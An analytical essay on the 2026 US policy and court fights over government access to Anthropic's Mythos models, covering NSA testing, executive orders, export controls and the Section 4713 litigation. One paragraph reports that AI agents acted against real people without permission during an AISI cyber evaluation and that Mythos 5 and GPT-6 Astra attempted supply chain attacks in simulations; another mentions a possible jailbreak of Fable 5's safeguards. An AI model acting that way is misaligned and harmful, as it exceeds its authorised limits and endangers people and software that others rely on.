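On April 16 Axios quoted one person as saying that "every agency except War wants to" use Anthropic's technology. The person gave the example of the Department of Energy, which had no stake in the Pentagon's argument over who sets the rules for military AI. The claim was surely an exaggeration, but the Treasury was negotiating for access to Mythos Preview, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was among the officials trying to get it for civilian agencies more broadly. A testing center at the Commerce Department reportedly already had the model.

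CISA did not have access to Mythos, two sources told Axios for an April 21 story, although Anthropic had briefed the agency. This was odd because banks and power companies look to CISA for advice on which threats to deal with first, and some of the companies it advises already had more experience with the model than it did. Axios could not tell whether the cuts and turmoil at CISA contributed.

Other officials were less keen. One accused Anthropic of "fear tactics" in its warnings about hacking, but also thought the government had a duty to evaluate every leading model. Interest in Mythos also varied among chief information officers, depending partly on how good their existing security was.

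Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, told CyberScoop on April 28 that Mythos would make a novice hacker more efficient, but that "the jury is still out" on how it would do against a network with human defenders and working alarms. AISI had expressed the same reservation about its own tests. Barbaccia thought the model could get through the government's long list of known software flaws much faster than an analyst could. But some of those flaws can be exploited only for a few billionths of a second while a computer starts up, and he wanted agencies to work out which systems were their "crown jewels" before spending effort on protection.

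Barbaccia's doubts were mainly about attack, so they bear only indirectly on whether agencies should have had the model. An agency scanning its own code does not have to get past any defenses. But if he was right, attackers with a similar model were less of a threat to well-run networks, and agencies had less reason to rush.

Nakasone, the retired general on OpenAI's board, had questioned the designation at a press briefing the week before Barbaccia spoke. He said he wanted the country "using all of our best [AI] models" and was uncomfortable that the government was leaving some unused. His view seems more credible because he was defending a competitor, although OpenAI had its own reasons to dislike a precedent that the Pentagon could use against any AI company.

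### Whether the NSA was using it

Barbaccia's statement that no federal agency had deployed Mythos seems to conflict with an April 19 Axios story, in which two sources said the NSA was using it. One source said use was spreading within the Pentagon, and one said the NSA was among the organizations whose access Anthropic had not announced. Axios could not determine how the NSA was using the model.

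Bloomberg later reported that the NSA was testing how well Mythos found flaws in Microsoft's software and comparing the model with tools the agency already had, according to eWeek's *NSA Tests Anthropic’s Mythos Model on Microsoft Security Flaws*. Officials were impressed by its speed and efficiency.

The two accounts would be consistent if, as the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said, agencies were evaluating the model and had not deployed it. His comments appeared in a story from The Register, a technology site, carried by the news aggregator Pulse Augur. On CNBC he added that the NSA and the Commerce Department evaluate all the leading models, including Chinese ones, according to Stocktwits' *Pentagon CTO Calls Anthropic’s Mythos A ‘National Security Moment’*. Michael had an obvious reason to play down the agencies' use of the model, because the NSA belongs to the department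 that had called Anthropic a security risk, but his description is close to that of Bloomberg's sources.

Barbaccia may also have meant only civilian agencies. Elsewhere in the interview he discussed the CIO Council, which coordinates technology policy for those agencies and does not speak for the NSA. Most likely, the NSA was testing the model on software it cared about, while no civilian agency was using it in its regular defenses. The claim that the model was used more widely in the Pentagon is harder to reconcile with this explanation, but only one source made it.

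The NSA tested more than Microsoft software. Senator Mark Warner later said the agency had confirmed that Mythos Preview found vulnerabilities in nearly all classified systems within hours during a controlled exercise, according to TechRadar's *Vulnerabilities uncovered in secret US government systems and software*. Officials clarified that the model had found the flaws but had not used them to break in. Almost any large system has some flaws, so how alarming this is depends on how serious they were. Still, it is the best evidence that the model could be useful on real government systems. The NSA's access was reportedly suspended afterwards, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic's Mythos Finds Critical Flaws in Classified US Systems*.

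### How long Anthropic's lead lasted

In mid-April, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark predicted that other systems like Mythos would appear soon, Nextgov/FCW reported. By early May, Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* was describing OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as a match for Mythos.

That slightly overstated GPT-5.5's performance. It finished The Last Ones in three of ten attempts, the same as the early version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested first and half the success rate of the newer version. Epoch AI put GPT-5.5 about three months ahead of the trend and Mythos Preview seven months ahead. Even so, an agency that was nervous about Anthropic could now get much of the same ability from a company that was not in a dispute with the Pentagon.

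Both companies' models kept improving at cyber tasks. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June, and in a test of complete simulated attacks it succeeded in 36.7% of runs, against 29.2% for Mythos Preview. Anthropic found that the next model, Mythos 5.1, did at least as well as Mythos 5 across the company's own cyber tests. Irregular, a security testing company, worked with OpenAI to test GPT-6 Astra. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 difficult challenges based on real systems, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had solved 34. The two companies' results come from different tests, so they don't show which company was ahead by December.

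Potential attackers were catching up too. AISI found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. With that lag, something close to Mythos Preview would have been freely available between August and November 2026, or somewhat later given how far ahead of the trend Mythos Preview was. By December, the head start that agencies were hoping for in April had mostly run out.

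The newer models also gave agencies a new reason to be careful. AISI disclosed that AI agents had acted against real people and organizations without permission during one of its cyber evaluations. In October it examined why Mythos 5 had attempted a supply chain attack, which means tampering with software that others rely on. This danger differs from the one in the Pentagon's memorandum, in which the Pentagon feared that Anthropic itself might sabotage its product. AISI also found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted the same kind of attack in simulations, and did so more often than the company's earlier models.

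Access to Anthropic therefore mattered less to an agency in December than it had in April, when only Anthropic could supply this level of ability and it chose who could use it. By December OpenAI was a serious alternative, so an agency no longer needed Mythos to get that ability. Anthropic had also loosened its own restrictions. In October it opened an expanded program in which qualifying security professionals could apply for one of three levels of access to its most capable models, including Mythos 5.1. An agency might still have wanted Mythos as well as a rival, as the NSA did when it compared the model with its other tools.

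## What the White House did next, and which agencies got access

The White House does not seem to have published the guidance that Axios described. Trump signed an executive order on AI on June 2 and a memorandum for the national security agencies on June 5, but neither mentions Anthropic. Some agencies got the company's models anyway, while others were still waiting for permission. On June 12, the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's two newest models under export law, which is unrelated to the Pentagon's designation.

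### The June executive order

Trump was due to sign an AI executive order on May 21 but called off the ceremony. SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026) quotes him as telling reporters, "I didn't like certain aspects of it. I postponed it," and says several technology executives had reportedly objected to the text. Trump signed a revised version on June 2. The Federal Register lists it as Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

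Earlier drafts had asked AI developers to give the government 90 days of access to a powerful new model before releasing it. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) notes that the signed order asks for up to 30 days. SiliconANGLE called the signed order narrower than the May version, but an editor's note in Pompilio's *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (2026) described it as nearly identical to a draft that Politico had published on May 22. Both could be right, because shortening the period from 90 days to 30 matters a lot to companies even though it barely changes the text.

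Most of the order is about defending computer networks. The passage closest to the April report gave the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through CISA, 30 days to issue directives and other guidance. Among other things, these documents had to "facilitate access to cybersecurity tools and services including, where appropriate, covered frontier models". The access was for federal agencies, state and local authorities, and operators of critical infrastructure such as rural hospitals and community banks. CISA had to consult OMB, the national security adviser and the national cyber director.

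A "covered frontier model" is one whose hacking abilities pass a threshold that officials set using classified tests. The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials. Mythos Preview was an obvious candidate, but no model had qualified when Trump signed the order because officials still had 60 days to develop the tests. The arrangement was also a little awkward because the NSA is part of the Pentagon, so one of Hegseth's subordinates would decide whether a model from a company Hegseth had designated a supply chain risk was powerful enough for special treatment.

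In the order, Trump did not mention Anthropic, the designation, his own stop-use order of February or any OMB directive against the company. He included a standard clause that preserves "the authority granted by law to an executive department or agency". That clause covers Hegseth's power to exclude suppliers under Section 4713, so the order did not change the designation. It generally encouraged the use of advanced models "where appropriate", but gave agencies such as Treasury no specific permission to buy Claude.

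The order also left out the draft language on vendors' control that had circulated in the spring. In May, the IBM Center for The Business of Government's *Weekly Roundup* (2026) had said it was unclear whether an executive order would include that language. Leaving it out helped Anthropic, which could return to civilian agencies without facing its February dispute again in a presidential order. But a shorter version of the same idea appeared three days later in the memorandum for national security agencies.

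### The memorandum for national security agencies

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) covers the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and any other agency that uses national security systems. It replaced a memorandum from the Biden administration.

Parts of it favored Anthropic. Trump told these agencies to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals without delay". He gave them 120 days, until early October, to change their procurement processes so they could quickly bring in models from several vendors. He did not tell them to designate uncooperative companies as supply chain risks or to adopt the "all lawful uses" term, as Bloomberg noted in a story carried by The Star.

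Other parts of the memorandum were closer to the Pentagon's position. Agencies must ensure that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system their staff depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. If a company has repeatedly acted against the memorandum's policies, the responsible officials must end its contracts, including its work as a subcontractor, as far as the law permits.

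Whether Anthropic would fail this test is debatable. On the evidence in the California case, it could not shut down a copy of Claude that the Pentagon already had, and its two usage restrictions were only promises in a contract. A hostile official could still argue that forbidding some uses counts as preventing use, or that Anthropic's conduct in the negotiations was a pattern, while a friendlier official could conclude that the same text allows buying Claude. Breaking Defense (2026) said the memorandum's effect would depend heavily on how officials carried it out, citing the uncertainty over contract language as one example.

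Agency heads may make exceptions to the memorandum's requirement to end contracts, for up to a year at a time, for tests, sharing intelligence on threats, or work that is critical to a mission. They must report each exception to two White House advisers within 30 days. The NSA's trials of Mythos Preview would fit these criteria well. But the exceptions do not cancel Hegseth's designation or the Pentagon's order to remove Anthropic's products, so an NSA team would still have needed an exemption from the Pentagon's chief information officer.

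Trump gave OMB one task relevant to the April report. OMB and the committee that sets rules for national security systems had 90 days to write a policy on how agencies govern AI in those systems. The policy would not have covered the Treasury's ordinary office network, and the instructions do not mention Anthropic. Trump also promised a classified annex within the same 90 days, which ended on September 3. If officials wrote rules for how the intelligence agencies could use Mythos, the annex would be a natural place to put them, and the public would not see them.

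### What became of the draft guidance

Axios had described both an executive action and guidance for agencies. The executive action probably became the June 2 order. The national cyber director's office had been discussing that order with AI companies since late April, which matches Axios's account of the meetings, and the order deals with agencies' access to advanced models. If so, any wording meant to ease the fight with Anthropic either was removed before Trump signed the order or consisted only of the general passage on access.

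In April, OMB told Nextgov/FCW that it was not planning any policy change on access to Mythos, and no OMB memorandum clearing agencies to use Anthropic came to light over the summer. Officials could have sent instructions privately, but the technology chiefs who would have needed them complained in June that they had none, so any guidance issued before then had not reached them.

One likely reason the White House didn't publish the guidance is that it had less need for it. The California injunction had already freed 17 agencies from Trump's stop-use order, and GSA had reopened its catalogue to Anthropic. Publishing the guidance would have meant contradicting the Pentagon in writing to achieve something a judge had mostly done already.

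The White House was also short of people to finish the guidance, and those who remained were arguing. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported on June 18 that Cairncross, the national cyber director, had clashed with Treasury Secretary Bessent over the administration's response to AI. Cairncross thought the Treasury was too involved, while Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross was acting without enough urgency. The June 2 order may have made the dispute worse, because it put the Treasury in charge of a new clearinghouse for software flaws and gave Cairncross only a consulting role. Cairncross's head of policy was about to leave. David Sacks, the president's main AI adviser, had already moved to an outside advisory council, and his colleague Sriram Krishnan planned to leave by the end of June.

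### Agencies still waiting in June

On June 10 Washington Technology, citing five people familiar with the matter, reported that some of the officials who run agencies' computer systems wanted to know why they could not have Mythos at all, while others wanted instructions on how to scan their networks with it. Most of the anger was at the national cyber director's office, which had largely prevented agencies from making their own decisions about AI models while it spent much of its time talking to companies about policy.

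One of the five said that many agencies were "arbitrarily blocked" and described a "general prohibition" on anyone who wanted to engage further with Anthropic. Another said, "Nobody briefed us". Anthropic had briefed the agencies' chief information officers on Mythos in early May, so they were learning about the model from its seller rather than the White House.

If the cyber director's office was enforcing Trump's February order, the 17 agencies named in the injunction could not lawfully have complied. But if it was controlling who could use a powerful hacking tool, the injunction would not have applied. The second explanation seems more likely, because the office was delaying decisions about AI models in general. If so, the designation was no longer the main obstacle for these agencies, because they could still have been waiting for Cairncross's approval after winning every lawsuit.

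At least one of the five sources defended the office, saying it had sometimes lobbied for wider access to advanced models, though perhaps not consistently. The office did not respond to Washington Technology's request for comment. All five sources were anonymous, and only one was quoted using the phrase "general prohibition," so it may overstate what agencies had been told.

### CISA gets Mythos Preview

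Axios reported in April that CISA did not have Mythos Preview while other agencies were using it. In June, Washington Technology's *White House discussions are weighing giving CISA Mythos access* (2026) reported that senior officials had spent several weeks discussing a plan for CISA to scan other agencies' networks with the model. The article cited three sources, including a White House official who said access was "imminent".

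CISA could look for flaws that outsiders could reach from the internet and tell each agency what it had found, though the agency would still have to fix them. The plan made practical sense because Anthropic would have to trust one government team with the model instead of dozens, and small agencies would not need their own experts to run it. Nick Andersen, CISA's acting director, told reporters that "Nothing's a magic wand" and that there would be "a training curve".

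CISA had full access to Mythos Preview by about June 10, according to Defense One's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026), which cited a US official and a second person. The official said the cyber director's office had not yet set clear parameters for how CISA should use the model. Barbaccia's April email had led agencies to expect instructions before they received the model.

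CISA had also just issued the directive that Trump's June 2 order called for. Washington Technology had earlier reported that the directive was meant to make agencies address the most urgent risks to their networks first. That would be useful to an agency with or without Mythos, whereas the guidance in the April report was about how to adopt Anthropic's models.

### Agencies that bought Claude

Anthropic sold ordinary Claude to anyone, so it was easier to get than Mythos Preview. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting and telecommunications, ordered Claude in May and again in July through Carahsoft, a company that resells software to the government. FedScoop found both orders in federal contract records (*Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues*, 2026).

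These orders are limited but unusually solid evidence, because they are contract records rather than an anonymous official's account of what an agency hopes to do. The California injunction did not name the FCC, so the agency could have treated Trump's February post as an instruction still in effect to stop using Anthropic. Instead, it was buying Claude within weeks of the April report. Either the White House had given it private assurance or, more simply, its lawyers had concluded that nothing stopped it.

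The Department of Energy's top technology official told FedScoop that "everybody wants" Claude and that the department had first bought it in 2024. The comments fit what an administration official had told Axios about the department in April. They do not show how much Claude the department was using by September, and its nuclear security arm had stopped work with Anthropic in March.

### The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

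In June Anthropic released two models built on the same underlying system. Fable 5 was for the general public and had safeguards to limit certain cybersecurity tasks, such as finding software vulnerabilities. Mythos 5 had some of those safeguards removed, and Anthropic gave it only to selected users.

On Friday, June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Amodei that Anthropic now needed a license to let any foreign national use either model. The requirement applied to "any destination worldwide", according to the letter quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). It also applied inside the United States, because American law treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national as an export even when it happens within the country. Anthropic's foreign employees also lost access.

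Anthropic switched off both models for everyone that night. According to Fortune (2026), it argued that the order was so broad that it had no choice. A company that sells a model over the internet doesn't usually know each user's nationality, and its customers may have built the model into products used by people it has never dealt with. Anthropic called the order a "misunderstanding" and kept its other models running, including Claude Opus 4.8. CISA apparently kept its access to Mythos Preview, since Defense One described that access as current five days later.

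Lutnick did not explain in his letter why the restrictions were necessary, though he cited laws on civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence. Anthropic said the concern was a possible way to "jailbreak" Fable 5, or get past its safeguards. It described the problem as narrow and said it had not received detailed written support for the government's position, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

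A jailbreak would explain the controls on Fable 5 fairly well, because anyone who got past the safeguards on that public model would have had something close to Mythos 5. It is a weaker explanation for the controls on Mythos 5, which already lacked some of the safeguards and was available only to users Anthropic had chosen. Perhaps officials worried about foreign nationals among those users, or wrote one rule for both models because they shared an underlying system.

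### Whether Commerce had the power

The law firm Greenberg Traurig called this the first known American use of export controls on a particular advanced AI model. The letter relied on two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. A Commerce regulation also lets the department tell an individual company that it needs a license for particular exports. This "is informed" requirement, as lawyers call it, allowed Lutnick to send Anthropic a letter instead of issuing a public rule for the whole industry.

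The main legal doubt is whether anything left the country. When someone in Paris asks Fable 5 a question, they receive text, but the model stays on a server. An essay in the Harvard Law Review said it was unsettled whether the provider has exported anything in that exchange. If it has not, the license requirement would have covered little ordinary use, though sending a copy of the model abroad would much more clearly be an export. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) similarly said that Lutnick had stretched laws on transferring technology to cover merely using it.

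*Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), dated June 18, called the action a "significant new application" of export control powers and raised concerns about American competitiveness. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the controls in advance and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026). The NSA and CISA may therefore have had no formal chance to object before Anthropic's newest model became unavailable.

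The letter was also hard to reconcile with the order Trump had signed ten days earlier, under which early government access to new models was voluntary. Trump specified that officials could not use the section on early access to create a mandatory license for releasing a model. Lutnick did not break this rule, because he relied on a different law. But Anthropic had gone from a voluntary scheme to a compulsory license in less than two weeks, so companies had good reason to wonder how voluntary the scheme would be in practice.

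### The NSA's loss and the end of the controls

DiMolfetta (2026), in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*, reported on June 24 that the restrictions had reached the NSA, one of Anthropic's most important government users. Lutnick's letter did not by itself require this, because it restricted access by foreign nationals and the NSA employs American citizens. The agency could have lost the model because Anthropic had disabled it for all customers, or because the White House had separately limited its use. Only parts of the NSA lost access, which suggests a more selective decision, since a general shutdown would presumably have affected the whole agency.

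Either way, the White House was now associated with taking an Anthropic model away from an agency inside the Pentagon, two months after Axios had reported that the White House was trying to help agencies get one. The two aims are compatible, since an official could want CISA to scan federal networks with Mythos Preview and also think that Anthropic had released that model's successor too quickly. But an agency deciding whether to build its defenses around Anthropic's models would have noticed that it could lose access to the newest one over a weekend.

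The administration relaxed the controls in stages, clearing more than 100 organizations for access before lifting all restrictions. Mayer Brown quoted a statement, apparently from Anthropic, in which the company looked forward to "broader availability" in the coming weeks. The company also said it was working with the administration on the framework in Trump's June 2 order and on "a repeatable process for future model releases".

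On June 30 Lutnick announced that "the controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. He said his department had evaluated the "diversion risks now presented" by the two models, meaning the risk of them reaching people who should not have them. The word "now" suggests that Anthropic changed something during the review, perhaps the safeguards on Fable 5.

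### How the controls differed from the designation

The export controls and the supply chain risk designation both restricted Anthropic on national security grounds, but they serve different legal purposes.

| | Section 4713 designation | June export controls |
|---|---|---|
| Who imposed it | Hegseth, for the Pentagon | Lutnick, for the Commerce Department |
| The danger | Anthropic could sabotage or manipulate its own products | Foreign adversaries could use the models |
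| What it restricts | The Pentagon's purchases and its contractors' work for it | Anthropic's supply of two models to foreign nationals |
| Effect on a civilian agency | None directly | None directly, but the agency lost both models when Anthropic disabled them |
| A way through | An exemption for critical missions | A license from the Commerce Department |
| How it can end | Hegseth withdraws it or a court strikes it down | The Commerce Department withdrew it on June 30 |

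The reasons behind them are in tension. Hegseth had treated Anthropic's products as unsafe for the American military to depend on, while Lutnick treated them as so useful that the United States had to keep them from its rivals. A government can believe both, since a dangerous tool may also be unreliable. But the second belief is normally a reason for American agencies to use the products themselves.

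The controls also limited what the draft guidance could have done. Permission from OMB to buy Mythos 5 would have been useless to civilian agencies during those 18 days, because Anthropic had switched the model off. Even if Anthropic had restored it for Americans, an agency with foreign nationals among its staff or contractors would have had to deny those people access or wait for a license.

### "In tune" and "still a designated supply chain risk"

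By early September Lutnick was the administration's friendliest public voice on Anthropic. On September 2 he shared a stage with Tom Brown at a G20 technology meeting in North Carolina, and afterwards he told Bloomberg that Anthropic and the government were "in tune together". The next day Michael posted that the designation still applied at the Pentagon and in the defense industry. He ended the post with "Thank you for your attention to this matter!", a phrase Trump often uses.

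"It seems contradictory because it is," Jessica Tillipman, the procurement law specialist, told FedScoop. She thought none of it had made sense since the original designation, given reports that the NSA was using Mythos. But the two remarks do not conflict as statements of law, because Lutnick, who had no power over the Pentagon's purchases, was describing a relationship, and Michael was describing a legal finding. Lawyers told FedScoop that Michael probably meant the Section 4713 designation, which was still before the D.C. Circuit after the California court had struck down the other one a week earlier.

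Michael's words about the defense industry were less clear. Simona Grossi, a law professor at Loyola Marymount University who had filed a brief supporting Anthropic, said they needed clarification because the California court had also struck down Hegseth's wider ban on contractors' dealings with the company. Michael could have meant only that contractors must keep Claude out of their work for the Pentagon, which would accurately describe the surviving designation, or that they should avoid Anthropic altogether, which would repeat a threat the court had just rejected. His spokespeople did not clarify the post when FedScoop asked.

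Grossi also said the mixed messages could do damage, because other businesses "might not feel comfortable" working with Anthropic for fear of becoming the administration's next target. A missile contractor that read both statements would have been sensible to follow Michael's, since Lutnick could not protect its Pentagon contracts.

The D.C. Circuit upheld the Section 4713 designation later in September, so the Pentagon still could not use Anthropic's products without an exemption, while civilian agencies could make their own decisions. Carahsoft could keep selling Claude to the FCC, but could not supply it to the Army without an exemption.

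## What the courts decided and what that leaves to the White House

Anthropic had to challenge the Section 4713 designation in the D.C. Circuit. Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026) explains that an appeals court generally cannot be the first to hear other kinds of claims. Judge Rita Lin in California therefore heard Anthropic's other claims, which concerned the Section 3252 designation, Trump's stop-use order and Hegseth's wider ban on contractors. Neither court had to follow the other, and they disagreed.

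### The spring rulings

Lin ruled first, issuing a preliminary injunction on March 26. Such an injunction blocks the government's actions while a case continues and requires the plaintiff to show it will probably win. Techdirt's *Hegseth’s War On Anthropic Encounters The First Amendment* (2026) quotes her as inferring from the record that the government was punishing Anthropic "for criticizing the government's contracting position in the press". She also thought the Section 3252 designation itself was probably unlawful, partly because Hegseth had announced the result before the Pentagon wrote down its reasons.

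Anthropic had asked the D.C. Circuit on March 11 to suspend the Section 4713 designation, which Lin's injunction did not cover. The court refused on April 8. The three judges said the case raised "novel and difficult questions." They did not say who was likely to win and instead compared the harm to each side.

Anthropic stood to lose money that it could never recover, but the judges thought the risk was "relatively contained", citing Amodei's own words. He had reassured customers on March 5 that the designation would not affect the vast majority of them, and had told his staff that the public saw the company as heroes and that it was now second in the app store. The judges weighed this risk against an ongoing war, during which they did not want to make the military keep a supplier it had rejected.

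The decision was only a partial victory for the government, since the judges also called Anthropic's challenges substantial and sped up the case. Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche called it a "resounding victory for military readiness", MeriTalk reported. The judges told both sides to explain whether Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivering them, and much of the final ruling would depend on whether it could do so before delivery.

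At the hearing on May 19, Katsas and Rao asked Anthropic's lawyer most of the hard questions, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Katsas said the Pentagon would still be concerned even without the fear of a kill switch, because "the model is unpredictable." Axios noted that this is true of every company's AI models. In early June the Pentagon refused to reconsider the designation, and Anthropic filed a second petition, which the court joined to the first.

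### Judge Lin's ruling of August 27

Lin decided the California case without a trial, by summary judgment, because the important facts were not in dispute. She had hinted at the result at a July 30 hearing, saying the record had "gotten worse for the government", according to Fortune (2026).

For its retaliation claim in the California court, Anthropic had to show that its speech was protected, that the government's actions would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for those actions. The government argued that statements tied to a contract negotiation were not protected. Lin disagreed, because Anthropic had been discussing the proper limits on the government's use of AI, which is a matter of public concern. She relied mainly on officials' own writing as evidence of motive. Hegseth had attacked the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric" in his post,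 and Michael had complained in his memorandum that Anthropic had "opted to publicly spat" with the Pentagon.

The government then had to prove that it would have done the same if Anthropic had kept quiet. Its lawyers said it would have, because Anthropic's refusal of the contract term created the risk. Lin rejected this largely because of the chronology. The Pentagon had accepted the two usage restrictions for two years, had given Anthropic a security clearance during that time, and had recorded no fear of sabotage until the dispute reached the press. The posts by Trump and Hegseth also came a day after Amodei's public statement. But Amodei both refused the term and criticized it in that statement, so the timing doesn't show which of the two prompted the posts.

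The government's lawyers also argued that officials who wanted to punish speech would not have kept negotiating. Lin thought the government had been punishing the company in public while bargaining with it in private. She asked whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment, and the government's lawyer would not answer yes or no.

On due process, Lin held that Anthropic should have had notice and a chance to reply before the government acted. She did not decide whether Anthropic had a right to keep its existing contracts, but she found that it had a right to compete for federal work and that the government took this away while publicly calling the company a danger. She relied on a D.C. Circuit decision from nine days earlier in favor of Hesai, which the Pentagon had labeled a "Chinese military company". An emergency could have excused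 the lack of notice, but the Pentagon controlled when it would install any new version of Claude. An earlier hearing would also have let Anthropic correct the Pentagon's mistaken belief that the company could access models already in use.

Lin read Section 3252 as a law about covert acts and hacks, and a supplier that openly insists on its contract terms commits neither. The government had conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other company's AI, and many vendors could hide something harmful in an update. Anthropic stood out, she wrote, because it had asked questions and explained its refusal in public. If that made a company an adversary, the limits Congress placed on the Secretary would be "meaningless".

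The Pentagon had also skipped steps that the law and its own regulation required. Lin found no evidence that Hegseth had considered less intrusive measures. The risk assessment came from Michael, who was then negotiating the contract, instead of from the under secretary for intelligence. The government called these mistakes harmless, but Lin thought fuller information might have changed Hegseth's mind.

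She concluded that the official reasons were probably a pretext, partly because they kept changing. In a declaration on March 17, Michael said Anthropic was "reasonably likely" to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. In another declaration a week later, he dropped this claim and discussed only the risk from updates.

Lin rejected some of Anthropic's claims, including its argument that the president had no power to order every agency to stop using its products. She reasoned that a president who exceeds a statute does not automatically violate the Constitution, and that Anthropic had cited the relevant procurement laws only in passing. So her ruling does not stop Trump from directing agencies' choice of suppliers for a lawful reason, whether that means readmitting Anthropic or excluding it again.

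Anthropic also claimed that the agencies had imposed a penalty no law authorized. It won this claim against the Pentagon and the eight civilian agencies that had made final decisions. It lost the claim against the five that had taken only interim steps, but won against them on retaliation and due process. Four defendants that had done nothing, including the Executive Office of the President, won on every claim.

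Lin held that Anthropic was entitled to a permanent injunction and to have the Section 3252 designation and Hegseth's wider ban set aside. The Pentagon could still end its contracts with Anthropic by ordinary means. She refused the government's request for a seven-day delay, noting that it had obeyed the March injunction for five months without showing any harm. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) describes an appeal by the government as likely.

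### The D.C. Circuit's ruling of September 25

Four weeks later Katsas, joined by Rao, upheld the Section 4713 designation over Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson's dissent. The case depended largely on the meaning of two verbs in the statute, which covers the risk that any person may "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its function. The majority took "manipulate" to mean "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control" and "deny" to mean "to decline to grant or allow", according to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a trade group that had supported Anthropic in court.

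Neither meaning requires secrecy or a bad motive. Katsas had "no reason to doubt" that Anthropic meant well, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), but he wrote that the definition depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

The D.C. Circuit based its description of Anthropic's work on the company's own account. Anthropic trains Claude to follow a written set of principles, which it calls a constitution, and has blocked it from tasks such as making biological weapons. Government users had run into such limits more than once. The argument over the overseas operation then left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would "perform as needed and intended".

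This reasoning did not depend on a kill switch, because Anthropic can change what Claude will do each time it trains a new version. Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber".

This argument has a gap, because the dispute was over two contract terms that Anthropic had no technical way to enforce, while the refusals Katsas cited came from limits built into the model. Connecting the two requires predicting that a company with firm views about surveillance and weapons will build those views into a later version of the model. That prediction is plausible, and the majority upheld it partly because it thought courts owe the Pentagon "more deference" on national security.

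Katsas dealt with Anthropic's other objections more quickly:

- **Less intrusive measures.** Hegseth could make "a clean break" and did not have to examine every contractor's use of Claude.
- **Missing notice.** Any mistake was harmless, because the Pentagon sent its reasons on March 19, Anthropic replied, and Hegseth turned it down on June 3.
- **Due process.** The Pentagon needed to move quickly, so it could hear from Anthropic after the exclusion.
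- **Free speech.** Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety was protected, but the Pentagon excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term.

Henderson's dissent dealt only with the meaning of the statute, so she did not say whether the Pentagon had retaliated. She thought words like "sabotage" and "maliciously" narrowed the meaning of "manipulate", and that Congress had aimed at "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". She warned that under the majority's reading, any company that replaced Anthropic would have to agree to the Secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat".

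Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also objected that the majority relied on a dictionary when Congress's own words supported a different meaning. Henderson's reading fits the law's origins better, but the change from "an adversary" to "any person" favors the majority.

### Why the two courts disagreed

The rulings differ in large part because the courts applied different statutes, which also explains why they treated some of the same facts so differently. Katsas had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower law, so both courts could be right about what their own statute means.

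| Fact | Lin, August 27 | Katsas, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude refused some government requests | Anthropic fixed the problem at the CDC, and nobody there suspected malice | Anthropic's built-in limits can stop Claude from doing what officials ask |
| An Anthropic executive questioned a military use | Anthropic did nothing to stop the use, and Amodei told the Pentagon he had no objection | The Pentagon could no longer be sure that Claude would perform |
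| Anthropic trains each new version | The Pentagon tests each one and decides when to install it | The Pentagon has to keep taking new versions |
| Anthropic refused the contract term and said why in public | Its speech was a substantial motive for the punishment | Its refusal was the reason for the exclusion |

In the first three rows, Lin looked for signs of sabotage, while Katsas looked for signs that Claude might not follow instructions. The statutes cannot explain the difference in the fourth row, because the same First Amendment applied in both courts.

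The courts differed partly because Lin judged more of the government's conduct. She reviewed Trump's order to every agency and Hegseth's attempt to cut Anthropic off from the whole defense industry, both made in openly hostile posts. The D.C. Circuit reviewed an exclusion from Pentagon work, which looks much more like a customer's decision. But the main justification in both cases was Michael's memorandum, with its complaints about the press, and the judges disagreed about why Hegseth acted.

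Lin and the D.C. Circuit also disagreed about due process, even though Lin was following the D.C. Circuit's own *Hesai* decision. On August 19, the day after *Hesai*, Anthropic sent the D.C. Circuit a new ruling, presumably that one, but it did not change the result. One difference is that Section 4713 expressly allows a hearing afterwards in urgent cases, and Anthropic had had one by September.

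### The argument from Mythos

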